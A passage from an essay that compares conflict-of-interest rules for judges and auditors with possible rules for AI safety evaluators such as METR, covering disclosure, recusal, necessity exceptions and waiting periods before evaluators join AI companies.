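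A judge whose husband was an officer of Anthropic would have to withdraw from cases involving the company even if neither of them owned any of its shares. This supports Karnofsky's view that selling his wife's equity would not have made him impartial.

A judge whose impartiality is in doubt only because of appearances may explain the problem and continue if both sides agree. If she has a financial interest, she must step down, even if she discloses it fully and both sides consent. AI assessors could draw the same line, disclosing friendships and past jobs but refusing shares and salaries from companies they claim to judge impartially. Assessors also have too many readers to ask for their consent, which is another reason not to rely on disclosure when the tie is large.

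Courts also have an exception for cases in which every judge has a conflict. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled on the pay of federal judges, although all the justices had an interest in the answer, because otherwise nobody could have decided the case. AI evaluators are sometimes in nearly the same position. If everyone competent to examine a dangerous model has friends at the company, one of them should examine it and disclose the friendships. The exception should end once a competent person without such ties is available, so an evaluator who relies on it should show that she looked for one.

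An evaluator who hopes to work for an AI company later may have nothing to disclose, so a waiting period before taking such a job addresses this conflict better than disclosure does. But California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from changing jobs, so METR might be unable to hold a researcher to a waiting period.

The rule for auditors avoids this difficulty because it lets them take the job. A company can hire one of its auditors, but must then use a different audit firm for a while. The same rule would be a mistake in AI, because a company that disliked METR could get rid of it by hiring one of METR's researchers. A better rule would require the company to announce the hire and let a second evaluator, with the same access, recheck the researcher's last year of work on the company. Companies could still recruit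 the people who test them, but an evaluator who had been too lenient in the hope of a job would risk being found out just as she started it.
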